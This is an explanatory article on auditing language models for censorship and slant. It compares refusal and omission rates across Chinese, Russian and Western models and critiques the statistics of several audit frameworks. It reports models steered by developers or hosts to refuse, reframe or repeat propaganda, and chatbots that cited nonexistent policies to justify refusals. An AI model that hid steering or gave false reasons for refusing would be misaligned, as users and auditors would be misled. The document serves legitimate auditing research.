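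With 14 models, this rule can never detect an omission that three of them share, because the other 11 are only 79% of the panel. This matters for comparing countries, because if all three Chinese models left out the same crime, none of them would be marked. The rule can also err in the opposite direction, by marking one Chinese model for differing from the Western ones. Noels and colleagues warn that a mostly Western panel may exaggerate the omissions of other models.

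The results for English answers are mixed. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had an agreed accusation of a crime, so Wenxiaoyan's 33% omission rate for this group represents three people. It left out nearly as large a share of the accusations against African figures (28%). Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had some of the highest omission rates overall, but their answers were on average less than half as long as DeepSeek's, which left less room for any detail, including accusations.

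When answering in English, the Russian models rarely omitted accusations against Russian-born figures. Of the 47 such people with an agreed accusation, GPT-4o left it out for 23%, GigaChat for 8.5% and YandexGPT for 2%. Refusals may have removed some of the most sensitive people from this count.

### Company caution in Western models

Gemini with default filters refused 8% of requests about people born in the United States and 1% about people born in Russia. Almost all the refusals for the US-born group were error messages. With most filters off, Gemini refused 0.7% of requests about that group. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, but the error messages show that the filters caused most of the drop.

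No American law required Google to block these answers, though many readers would take it as evidence of state censorship if a Chinese model avoided its own country's politicians like this. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict its chatbot's answers about elections as a precaution, and the filters may reflect the same policy. A company has most of its customers at home and faces most of its lawsuits and press criticism there, so it has its own reasons to be careful about domestic politics. Some blocks may not be political. For example, a filter that users cannot switch off stopped Gemini's answer about Jeffrey Epstein, presumably because of his sexual offences.

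The low refusal rates of other Western models also depend on the prompt being harmless. Llama 3.1 refused almost nothing in the Ghent study, but *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), which used politically sensitive prompts, found that it refused requests with little or no harmful intent, as DeepSeek R1 did. Proprietary models have stricter policies and refuse more than open-source ones, according to *User preferences for large language model refusals*. Both Russian models in the Ghent study are proprietary, so they might have refused more than Llama even without pressure from the Russian government.

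Asking a model for its reasons does not establish whether the state or the company is responsible for its answers. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes models that cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince. The same models then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board found no sign that the policies existed. For GigaChat, the distinction between state and company is less meaningful, because the state controls the bank that built it.

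### How favourably models describe people

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 people, including writers, scientists and business leaders. In a new conversation, they told the same model that "someone" had written the description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, what the writer probably thought of the person. This method avoids asking a model directly for its political opinions, which tends to produce unstable answers. GPT-4 tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or nationalization, so the researchers could average the ratings by position.

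Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models gave relatively high ratings to anti-imperialists, Marxists, supporters of nationalization, and both supporters and critics of the United States. Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. Relative to the Chinese models, the American models were most favourable toward Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the model and the language, it can't separate their effects.

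Models from Arab countries differed most from the others, but there were only two, both fairly small. Every model graded its own text, so a difference in scores may come from the grading instead of the description. The analysis also leaves out refusals, which excludes some of the people whose descriptions are most likely to show state influence. When asked to rate its description of Navalny, GigaChat replied that it did not like changing the subject but was doing so now.

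Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more favourable answers about people with progressive views than other American models did, while xAI's Grok gave more favourable answers about advocates of national sovereignty. Baidu's model was closer to official Chinese priorities than Alibaba's Qwen was. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. Tijl De Bie, who worked on both studies, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could add up as more people use the models (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

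### Newer tests of Russian models

Developers have since replaced all 14 models that Noels and colleagues tested, so the reported rates are for late 2024. Buyl and colleagues also sent every query from Belgium. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) queried 15 models from 12 locations and found that moderation differed between locations by up to 60% in relative terms. A user in Moscow may therefore get different answers from those recorded in Belgium.

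More recent tests that include a Russian model are much smaller. In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi put questions based on Russian disinformation to chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Euronews (2026) reports that the audit used seven questions and six chatbots, including Yandex's assistant Alice. Samokhodskyi reports that Alice, answering in Russian, said that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged. General caution does not explain such answers. But the seven questions were all on Russian propaganda themes, so they can't show how Alice treats other governments, and Samokhodskyi does not claim to prove intent.

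A model's country of origin can also matter less than the instructions it receives. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), models judged historical disputes between countries while playing the role of a Chinese patriot. When the prompts were in Russian, GigaChat-Max sided with China in every dispute with Britain, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in about 90% of them.

On July 21, 2026, Russia Matters (2026) put nine questions to chatbots from the United States, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. The Russian chatbot Alice said the Russia-Ukraine war began on February 24, 2022, as did Claude and Mistral. Only the Ukrainian chatbot, Lapathoniia, answered 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, which is Ukraine's official position and one that many people in the West share. An audit that treated any answer that differed from the rest as distorted would have flagged Lapathoniia for a defensible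 answer and passed Alice.

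## Measuring disagreement when there is no agreed correct answer

On many political questions, such as when the war between Russia and Ukraine began, an auditor cannot look up the correct answer but can still measure how much one model's answers differ from those of other models. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use this idea, with statistical tests, to look for "proprietary alignment", meaning any shaping of a model's answers by its developer or host to suit that organisation's aims. This includes both deliberate steering under government pressure and a company's efforts to protect its own reputation.

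### Two ways to score the distance

The auditor chooses a target model, a baseline panel of models from other developers, and a domain, meaning a subject where steering seems likely. Arbabi and Kerschbaum had GPT-4o list topics and then write several questions on each. They told it which model was under audit and asked for "adversarial" questions that might expose censorship or slant in that model's answers. The target and the panel then answered the same questions.

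The first score uses embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For each question, the auditor averages the distances between the target's answer and every other model's answer, and then averages over the questions:

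E = (1/N) Σ_i [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k dist(t_i, b_ik) ]

N is the number of questions and K the number of models, including the target. The target's answer to question i is t_i, and panel model k's answer is b_ik.

For the second score, an LLM judge grades each answer, for example from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (full censorship or refusal). The auditor subtracts the panel's median grade from the target's grade on each question and takes the median of these differences:

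J = median_i [ g_i − median_k(h_ik) ]

Here g_i is the target's grade on question i and h_ik is panel model k's. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the step from 2 to 3 on such a scale need not be as large as the step from 8 to 9. This score still partly depends on a standard, because the scale describes an ideal answer as one that "acknowledges all perspectives equally". Subtracting the panel's grade removes the judge's preferences only where they affect all models alike.

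In an invented example, a target and three baseline models answer five questions.

| Question | Target's mean distance from the panel | Panel models' mean distance from each other | Target's grade | Panel's median grade | Difference in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

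On question 1, the target's answer is 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 away from the other three, an average of 0.06. The judge grades the panel's answers 1, 2 and 2 and the target's answer 9, a difference of 7. Over the five questions, the target's embedding score is 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the panel. Its judge score is 5, the median of 0, 1, 5, 7 and 8.

Welch's t-test checks whether chance could explain the gap between the two embedding scores. It divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, and does not assume that both sets of distances vary equally. In the example, the gap is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.011, so t is 2.7. If the target were no further from the panel than the panel models are from each other, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time.

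Medians have no such simple formula, so the second test is a bootstrap. A computer draws five questions at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the judge score. A draw of questions 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 would give a score of 7. Arbabi and Kerschbaum repeat this 20,000 times and count how often the target's score fails to exceed the panel's. In the example, if the panel's score is zero, this occurs only when question 2 is drawn at least three times, which happens in about 6% of draws. The judge test would therefore narrowly miss this target at the usual 5% threshold, although the embedding test would flag it.

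Because the judge score is a median, it can also miss steering that affects fewer than half the questions. A model that refused 40 of 100 questions and answered the other 60 just like its peers would score zero. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions, and those refusals alone would not have changed the median.

### DeepSeek's service and Meta's chatbot

Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested eight systems from six developers. DeepSeek R1 appeared twice, once on DeepSeek's service and once on Amazon's cloud platform. Llama 4 also appeared twice, as Meta's public chatbot and as the open-weight model. The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere's Command R+, Mistral Large and Jamba 1.5 Large. In each audit, one system was the target and the other seven formed the panel. Most of these models now have successors.

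| Questions | Target | Target's distance from the panel | Panel's internal distance | p-value of the embedding test | Judge score above the panel's (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on China | DeepSeek's service | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 and 7 |
| 100 on the US | DeepSeek's service | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 on Meta | Meta's chatbot | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 and 2.5 |

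On the China questions, the answers from DeepSeek's service were more than twice as far from the panel's as the panel's were from each other. The judge scores imply that the service got a grade of 7 or worse on about half of these questions, where 7 is the point at which an answer reframes the issue to fit an official account. All three tests had the same results with three other embedding programs, and with either judge on scales of two, four, seven and ten points, even though the judges often disagreed about single answers.

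Comparing the two DeepSeek copies with each other is more informative than comparing them with the panel. On the China questions, the Amazon copy's average distance from the other systems was 0.0286, about the same as Claude's. If both copies have the same weights, differences in training text cannot explain why only one deviated. The likely cause is something DeepSeek adds on its own service, such as a filter or a system prompt, although the two copies might be different versions of the model.

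The results for Meta show that a company can produce the same kind of deviation for its own reasons. Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers to sensitive questions about Meta, while the open Llama 4 did not. DeepSeek's service also scored high on questions about censorship by Meta, which have nothing to do with China. A filter that reacts to words such as "censorship" would explain this.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum also created models with a known amount of steering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on answers from DeepSeek's service and from Claude, with DeepSeek supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. On the China questions, the models' scores rose with the share of DeepSeek answers, and the difference was detectable after a single pass through the training data. This experiment measures the framework's sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect steering that is present,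 although they present it as a test of precision. To measure precision, they would also have needed to train models with harmless peculiarities and count how many of these the method flagged.

### Changing the panel

The two copies of DeepSeek are the only Chinese systems among the eight. Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that a panel of Eastern models could give different results, and their published averages allow a rough estimate of the difference. If other Chinese services answered the China questions much as DeepSeek's service does, their answers would lie 0.0227 from each other and from DeepSeek's, and 0.0561 from those of the original panel. In the table below, "Chinese" means such a service and "Western" means a model like those in the original panel.

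| Panel of seven | Panel's internal distance | DeepSeek as target | Western model as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Western | 0.0227 | 0.0561 | 0.0227 |
| 5 Western, 2 Chinese | 0.0386 | 0.0466 | 0.0322 |
| 4 Western, 3 Chinese | 0.0418 | 0.0418 | 0.0370 |
| 2 Western, 5 Chinese | 0.0386 | 0.0322 | 0.0466 |
| 7 Chinese | 0.0227 | 0.0227 | 0.0561 |

With three Chinese services in the panel, DeepSeek no longer stands out. With seven, a Western model looks exactly as deviant as DeepSeek did in the real audit, even though the models' answers are the same as before.

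Real panels would be less tidy. Chinese models differ a good deal from each other, and Pan and Xu found refusal rates among them ranging from 10% to 60%. Answers can also depend on the host. Amazon's copy of DeepSeek answered much like the Western models, so an auditor who ran Chinese models through American hosts might assemble a panel of Chinese-developed models that gave mostly Western answers.

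The judge score can change even more abruptly. Suppose the judge gives an 8 to every answer from DeepSeek and similar Chinese services, and a 2 to every Western answer. With four Western and three Chinese models in the panel, the median is 2 and DeepSeek scores 6. If the auditor replaces one Western model with a Chinese one, the median becomes 8 and DeepSeek scores zero. A Western target would then score −6, but the test flags only scores above the panel's, so it would flag neither model.

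A model's answers can also differ from every other model's without any obvious state influence. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini was neutral on the dispute over Kashmir, while every other model sided with India. Only Mistral diverged on the name "Persian Gulf". Mistral and DeepSeek supported China's construction of artificial islands, which the other models opposed or did not endorse.

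Some disagreements arise because models interpret the question differently. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) had nine models rate political actors' attitudes to "the regime" on a scale from −10 to +10. For one actor, five models gave −9 or −10 and four gave scores between +7 and +8. The models agreed on the facts but took "the regime" to mean different constitutional orders. Comparing embeddings or grades would show a large gap here, but finding the cause would require reading the answers.

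### Many questions, few models

The p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ for DeepSeek on the China questions means that the result would almost certainly hold up if GPT-4o wrote another hundred questions from the same instructions. It does not apply to other kinds of questions or to other services. The test included only one Chinese developer, so it does not show that Chinese models in general deviate, and adding more questions would not change that.

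Statisticians call a factor random if it stands for a larger population and fixed if it stands only for itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually pick models deliberately and do not try to generalise to others. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of six models on an unrelated subject, also analyses its models as a sample from a wider population. This makes the estimates much less precise, because six is a small sample.

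The four Chinese models Pan and Xu tested refused about 35% of the questions on average. If these four were a random sample of Chinese models, the 95% margin of error for that average would be about plus or minus 33 percentage points, no matter how many answers each model gave.

The contrast with the American models is weaker than it first appears. Each of the four Chinese models refused more often than any of the five American ones. If country made no difference and the nine models were independent, chance would produce that ordering only once in 126 times. But the models are not independent, because three of the American ones come from OpenAI and the other two are variants of Llama 2. With one entry per developer, there are four Chinese developers and two American ones, and chance would produce the same ordering once in 15 times, which is too often to meet the usual threshold for statistical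 significance.

### Models that share their errors

Models from different developers are not independent either. Arbabi and Kerschbaum explicitly assume that they are, but research on language models' errors contradicts this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

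Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests overlapping training data and similar post-training as possible causes.

A standard formula converts such correlations into the number of independent models that would provide the same amount of information:

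n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for 21 judges of product data, and higher correlations within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34).

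If the same correlation held for political questions, the seven baseline systems in the DeepSeek audit would be equivalent to about two independent ones. None of these studies measured errors on political questions, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Shared training data can distort an audit in two ways. If most of the panel learned from similar web pages, a model with different sources will look like an outlier even if nobody has steered it. And if all the models learned the same false claim, none of them will stand out. Including models from different countries helps less than one might expect. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), ten Chinese and ten American models answered two surveys on values, and all twenty answered more like American people than Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

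Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, creates a more direct link. A developer needs only the text that a rival's service returns, as *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) explains. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found high degrees of distillation in most of the models it examined, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. If several models in a panel learned from the same teacher model, they will partly reproduce its habits, including its refusals, and a researcher may count these as several separate opinions.

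### Treating each model as the target

Arbabi and Kerschbaum answer the objection that a high score might reflect ordinary differences between models by arguing that a varied panel already contains such differences, which raises the level a target has to exceed. They are partly right, since a varied panel does have larger internal distances. But Welch's test calculates its standard error from the variation between questions, so with enough questions even a trivial difference between models becomes statistically significant.

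Arbabi and Kerschbaum audited each of the eight systems in turn. On the China questions, the embedding test and the judges flagged only DeepSeek's service, and on the Meta questions they flagged only Meta's chatbot. On the US questions, the embedding test also flagged Claude (p = 3.5 × 10⁻⁸) and Meta's chatbot (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴). Neither judge found a significant deviation in these two systems, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum regard both results as false alarms caused by style. They recommend using embeddings as a first screening that takes little compute and the judges as confirmation.

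*Relative Bias* (2025), an earlier version of the framework, had a rule that would probably have prevented these false alarms because it accounted for the spread between models. A target counted as deviant only if it differed from the panel's average by more than 2.81 standard deviations of the panel models' own averages. That version also treated the panel's consensus as a stand-in for the truth, which the framework no longer does.

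Applied to the averages published in 2026, this rule would not flag Claude or Meta's chatbot. On the US questions, Claude is about 1.8 standard deviations above the other seven systems, and Meta's chatbot is about 2.0 above. On the China questions, DeepSeek's service is about 23 above. A standard deviation estimated from seven systems is imprecise, but no plausible correction would make 23 ordinary. The older rule is better suited to testing whether a model stands out from other models, and by that rule DeepSeek's service clearly does.

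They also reply that DeepSeek's service deviated on China but not on the United States. Like any comparison with control questions, this rules out a general quirk of style as the cause, but not one-sided training text about China. The normal answers from the Amazon copy make that second explanation unlikely too.

Auditing each model in turn cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge this, and say that such a bias could come from a common region or common training data, for example. With the imaginary panel of seven Chinese services, the same method would single out the Western model as clearly as it singled out DeepSeek in the real panel.

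### Adding consistency to the measurement

An auditor can also ask the same question several times. If a model gives a different wrong answer each time, it is probably guessing. If it gives the same unusual answer every time, something in its training or its host's instructions must favour that answer. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit called RAVEN that combines this consistency with how much the model's answers differ from those of other models.

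They put 360 questions on 12 topics, such as vaccination, immigration and Tesla, to five models and collected six answers to each question from every model. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each model's six answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belonged together if each implied the other. The spread across groups is the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. H is zero if all six answers mean the same, and 0.45 if five agree and one differs. RAVEN can flag a model only if H is at most 0.3, so all six answers have to agree. Min and colleagues found the same 14 flagged cases with limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but this doesn't show robustness, because six answers cannot produce a value between zero and 0.45.

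The model must also disagree with at least 60% of its peers. With four peers, that means three of them. A suspicion score then combines the two measures:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when all six answers agree. Divergence depends on how many peers disagree and how strongly. When asked whether philosophical principles justify uncertainty about vaccines, Mistral 7B replied every time that no valid arguments of this kind exist. All four peers disagreed, so it scored 100. If three peers disagree and divergence is 75, the score is 85, the minimum for the published list.

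RAVEN flagged only 14 of 1,800 combinations of model and question, spread across nine of the 12 topics. Mistral and GPT-4o had the most cases, and the DeepSeek model had none that scored 85 or more. This does not rule out political steering in DeepSeek, because none of the topics was specific to China. Two of the five models were also versions of Llama, which made the peers less varied.

To check that RAVEN could detect real steering, Min and colleagues trained four models to be negative about a celebrity. RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions about this person, depending on the model. But it also flagged an unmodified Llama 3.1 for consistently negative answers about the same celebrity. Min and colleagues say that flags are cases for further review and do not prove intent. Most of the flags on ordinary models support this caution. Mistral, for instance, consistently praised Tesla's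 handling of safety, and its French developer has no obvious reason to steer it that way.

### When a stable answer is a learned mistake

Ordinary errors can be stable too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about trivia and science, on which governments rarely have a position. When a model got one wrong, they sampled 15 more answers, and in many cases all 15 repeated the same error. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

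Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy, the measure RAVEN uses, can detect errors. It worked well on inconsistent errors. But when the errors were consistent, it ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a correct one between 36% and 54% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Another model may not share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Kim and colleagues found much more overlap, at least partly because their multiple-choice questions offered only a few ways to be wrong. In free text, a mistake about a scientific fact can therefore be both stable and specific to one model, which is the pattern that RAVEN flags. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause these errors, but they did not test either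 explanation.

A steered model may still give inconsistent answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt repeatedly. Even with the randomness setting at zero, 5% to 12% of prompts produced both results, and at a setting of 1.0, 12% to 24% did. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a deliberate policy can produce inconsistent behaviour. If a steered model gave the official answer 90% of the time, all six of its answers would agree on only 53% of questions, and RAVEN would miss the rest.

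Both of RAVEN's signals may also be growing for reasons unrelated to politics. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity in 25 ways and found a more mixed picture. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more consistent with themselves on 17 of the 22 measures where self-consistency changed significantly. They became less like each other on 14 of the 21 measures where similarity between models changed significantly, although the broad meaning of their answers, as measured by embeddings, became more alike. A fixed threshold for suspicion could therefore flag more answers each year even if steering did not increase.

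Qiu and colleagues also had people rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with these ratings at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a sentence-by-sentence comparison. Two answers that differ in one politically important sentence may therefore have very similar embeddings.

As with refusals, asking harmless questions of the same difficulty helps separate ordinary error from steering. If a model makes stable, unusual errors on 10% of questions about obscure chemists and 12% of questions about equally obscure dissidents, ordinary error is enough to explain the result. If the rates are 10% and 50%, ordinary error explains very little of the difference. One-sided training text could still explain it, because repetition in thousands of news articles can also make a model's false answer stable.

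## Changing only the country named in a request

One way around the shortage of independent models is to compare a model with itself. If a model helps with a petition in Canada but refuses to help with the same petition in China, its general caution cannot explain the difference. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind alongside an ordinary comparison of models from different countries. The comparison was inconclusive, but the experiment gave much clearer evidence that Chinese models treat Chinese politics differently from politics elsewhere.

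### Eight models compared by country

Liu and colleagues sent 116 harmful requests in English to four American and four Chinese models. Half the requests were political, and the other half asked for help with things like hacking, harassment and illegal goods. Liu and colleagues describe them as 58 matched pairs, but the two requests in a pair match only in how harmful they are.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused, political | Refused, other | Difference in points |
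|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 60.3% | 94.8% | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 89.7% | 100% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | US | 87.9% | 98.2% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 20.7% | 84.2% | −63.5 |
| Doubao | China | 96.6% | 100% | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 79.3% | 100% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 87.9% | 100% | −12.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91.4% | 100% | −8.6 |

The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The gap on the other requests was 5.7 points, so the difference-in-differences is 18.4 points, which suggests that the Chinese models are especially likely to refuse political requests.

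Even a precise estimate of this kind would be weak evidence of censorship. Liu and colleagues adapted the political requests from Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, which tests whether models will help with authoritarian rule. These are requests for help with things like manipulating elections, censoring the press or staging a coup, so a model that refuses them is not withholding political information. Gemini refused only a fifth of them, which makes the Chinese models look restrictive, but most people would call Gemini's answers a safety failure. The American models' refusal rates may also change for reasons unrelated to any state, because Free Systems reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train its models.

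### Seventy ways to label eight models

Liu and colleagues used a randomization test to check whether chance could produce a difference of 18.4 points. The test assumes that the developer's country makes no difference, so the labels "Chinese" and "American" are arbitrary and any four of the eight models could have been labeled Chinese. They recalculated the difference for each of the 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose those four models. The p-value is the share of the 70 results that are at least as large as the real one.

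If Claude and DeepSeek trade labels, for example, the "Chinese" group consists of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi and Claude, and the estimate rises to about 24 points, which is larger than with the correct labels. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.243, meaning that 17 of the 70 sets of labels produce a difference at least as large as the correct set does. About half of those 17 differences are in the opposite direction, which the test also counts.

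The real labels are one of the 70 sets, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/70, or 0.014. In a test that counts differences in both directions, each set also has a mirror image with the labels exchanged, so the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. (The number of sets with a difference at least as large as the real one should therefore be even. The published refusal rates give 18 instead of 17, which makes no practical difference.) The next possible value is 4/70, or 0.057, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the comparison could have reached significance only if no other division of the eight models had produced a difference as large. With three models from each country, it could not have reached significance.

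The estimate also depends heavily on which models it includes. It falls from 18.4 points to 16.8 without GPT-4o, and to −0.9 without GPT-4o and Gemini. Adding the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B to the Chinese group instead lowers it to 13.1. Liu and colleagues removed the two American models that refused the fewest political requests, so the gap was bound to shrink, and −0.9 is not a better estimate than 18.4. But if removing two models can eliminate the difference, the comparison cannot support a general claim about American and Chinese models.

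### Why more questions cannot replace more models

As in the audit of DeepSeek's service, asking more questions would not fix this. A simplified formula for the uncertainty of a group's average shows why:

variance = V_m/M + V_q/(M × N) + V_r/(M × N × R)

M is the number of models in the group, N is the number of questions, and R is the number of times each model answers each question. V_m measures how much models differ from each other, V_q how much one model's behaviour varies between questions, and V_r how much it varies between runs. Adding runs reduces only the V_r term, adding questions reduces both the V_q and V_r terms, and only adding models reduces the V_m term.

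The first term is by far the largest here. Among the four American models, the differences in the last column of the table have a standard deviation of about 25 points, so their average has a standard error of about 13 points. Measuring each model more precisely would hardly change that. If the eight models were random samples from their countries, the 95% margin around the 18.4 points would be roughly 39 points either way.

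According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), analysing a model's answers as if each came from a separate participant is pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that this mistake inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. When a study has very few models, the *Workflow* paper recommends treating differences between them as descriptions of those models only, and generalizing across questions instead. The second part of Liu and colleagues' study is better suited to that approach.

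### The same request in three places

Each request in the experiment begins "I am an ordinary citizen" and asks for help with something peaceful and lawful. One concerns a strike against a new minimum-wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan. A second version moves the strike to Lyon and Marseille, and a third to Riverton and Oakvale, which are meant to be fictional. Only the cities and the government's name change, so any two versions form a strictly matched pair, unlike the pairs in the comparison.

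The requests cover 18 topics, such as pensions, voter identification and rules for online speech. The user either supports or opposes the government's policy, and wants either to organize other people or to research and write something alone. With three kinds of place, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 18 = 216 requests, 72 for each kind.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
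| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign democracy. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and people who classified a sample of 480 found a similar gap (77% against 22%).

The results for single models show why comparing each model with itself is useful.

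| Model | China | Foreign democracy | Effect of naming China | Effect of organizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +38 | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | +79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +58 | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +74 | +19 |

Doubao refused most of the requests even when they were about France or Canada. In a comparison of models from different countries, this general reluctance would have made the Chinese group look more politically restrictive. Changing only the country named in the request avoids this problem, because it compares Doubao's refusal rate for China with its own rate for other places.

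For these four models, the margin of error from the choice of topics is about 6 points either way. Generalizing to other Chinese models is riskier because only four were tested. If those four were a random sample of Chinese models, the margin would be about 30 points, and the effect would still be well above zero. More models are still needed, but this experimental design provides much more information from a small number of them.

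### Testing whether two rates are close enough

The researcher uses the invented places to check whether the Chinese models react to place names in general. An equivalence test suits this better than an ordinary significance test, which may show no difference simply because there is too little data. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, then assumes the difference is larger than that unless the data rule it out.

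Liu and colleagues chose a margin of 10 points either way. The Chinese models refused 4.5 points more often for invented places than for foreign democracies, with a standard error of about 2 points. The difference is about 2.75 standard errors below the upper limit of +10 and much further from the lower limit of −10. The p-value for the upper limit is 0.004, so a true difference of 10 points or more is very unlikely.

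Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the two rates "statistically indistinguishable", because the 4.5-point difference between them is statistically significant in their own regression. The difference is still small compared with 62 points. The rates would have failed the test with a margin of 5 points.

The choice of names is a bigger problem. Riverton, Fairview and Springfield sound like American towns, and the United States has several real Springfields. The models may well have treated these places as part of an English-speaking democracy, so they would amount to a second set of foreign democracies. The foreign versions of the requests include no authoritarian states. Without requests about Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, it is unclear how far the Chinese models were reacting to China in particular and how far to any country where protest is dangerous.

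### Organizing and criticizing

Research on Chinese social media suggests that a model influenced by the Chinese state may be more likely to refuse requests that could help people organize than requests to criticize the government. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese services before censors could delete them. Censors were no more likely to delete posts that criticized the state, even harshly, than other posts. They did delete posts that could bring people together for collective action, whatever the posts said. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013), this applied to any large gathering that the state had not sponsored, whether or not it was a protest.

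On average, Chinese models refused requests to organize people more often than requests to criticize the government, as we would expect if the same priorities shaped these models.

| User's position | Writing alone | Organizing others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Opposes it | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by an average of 27.1 percentage points when a request involved organizing, and by 15.0 when it opposed the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organize support for a policy, which a simple rule against criticism would not explain.

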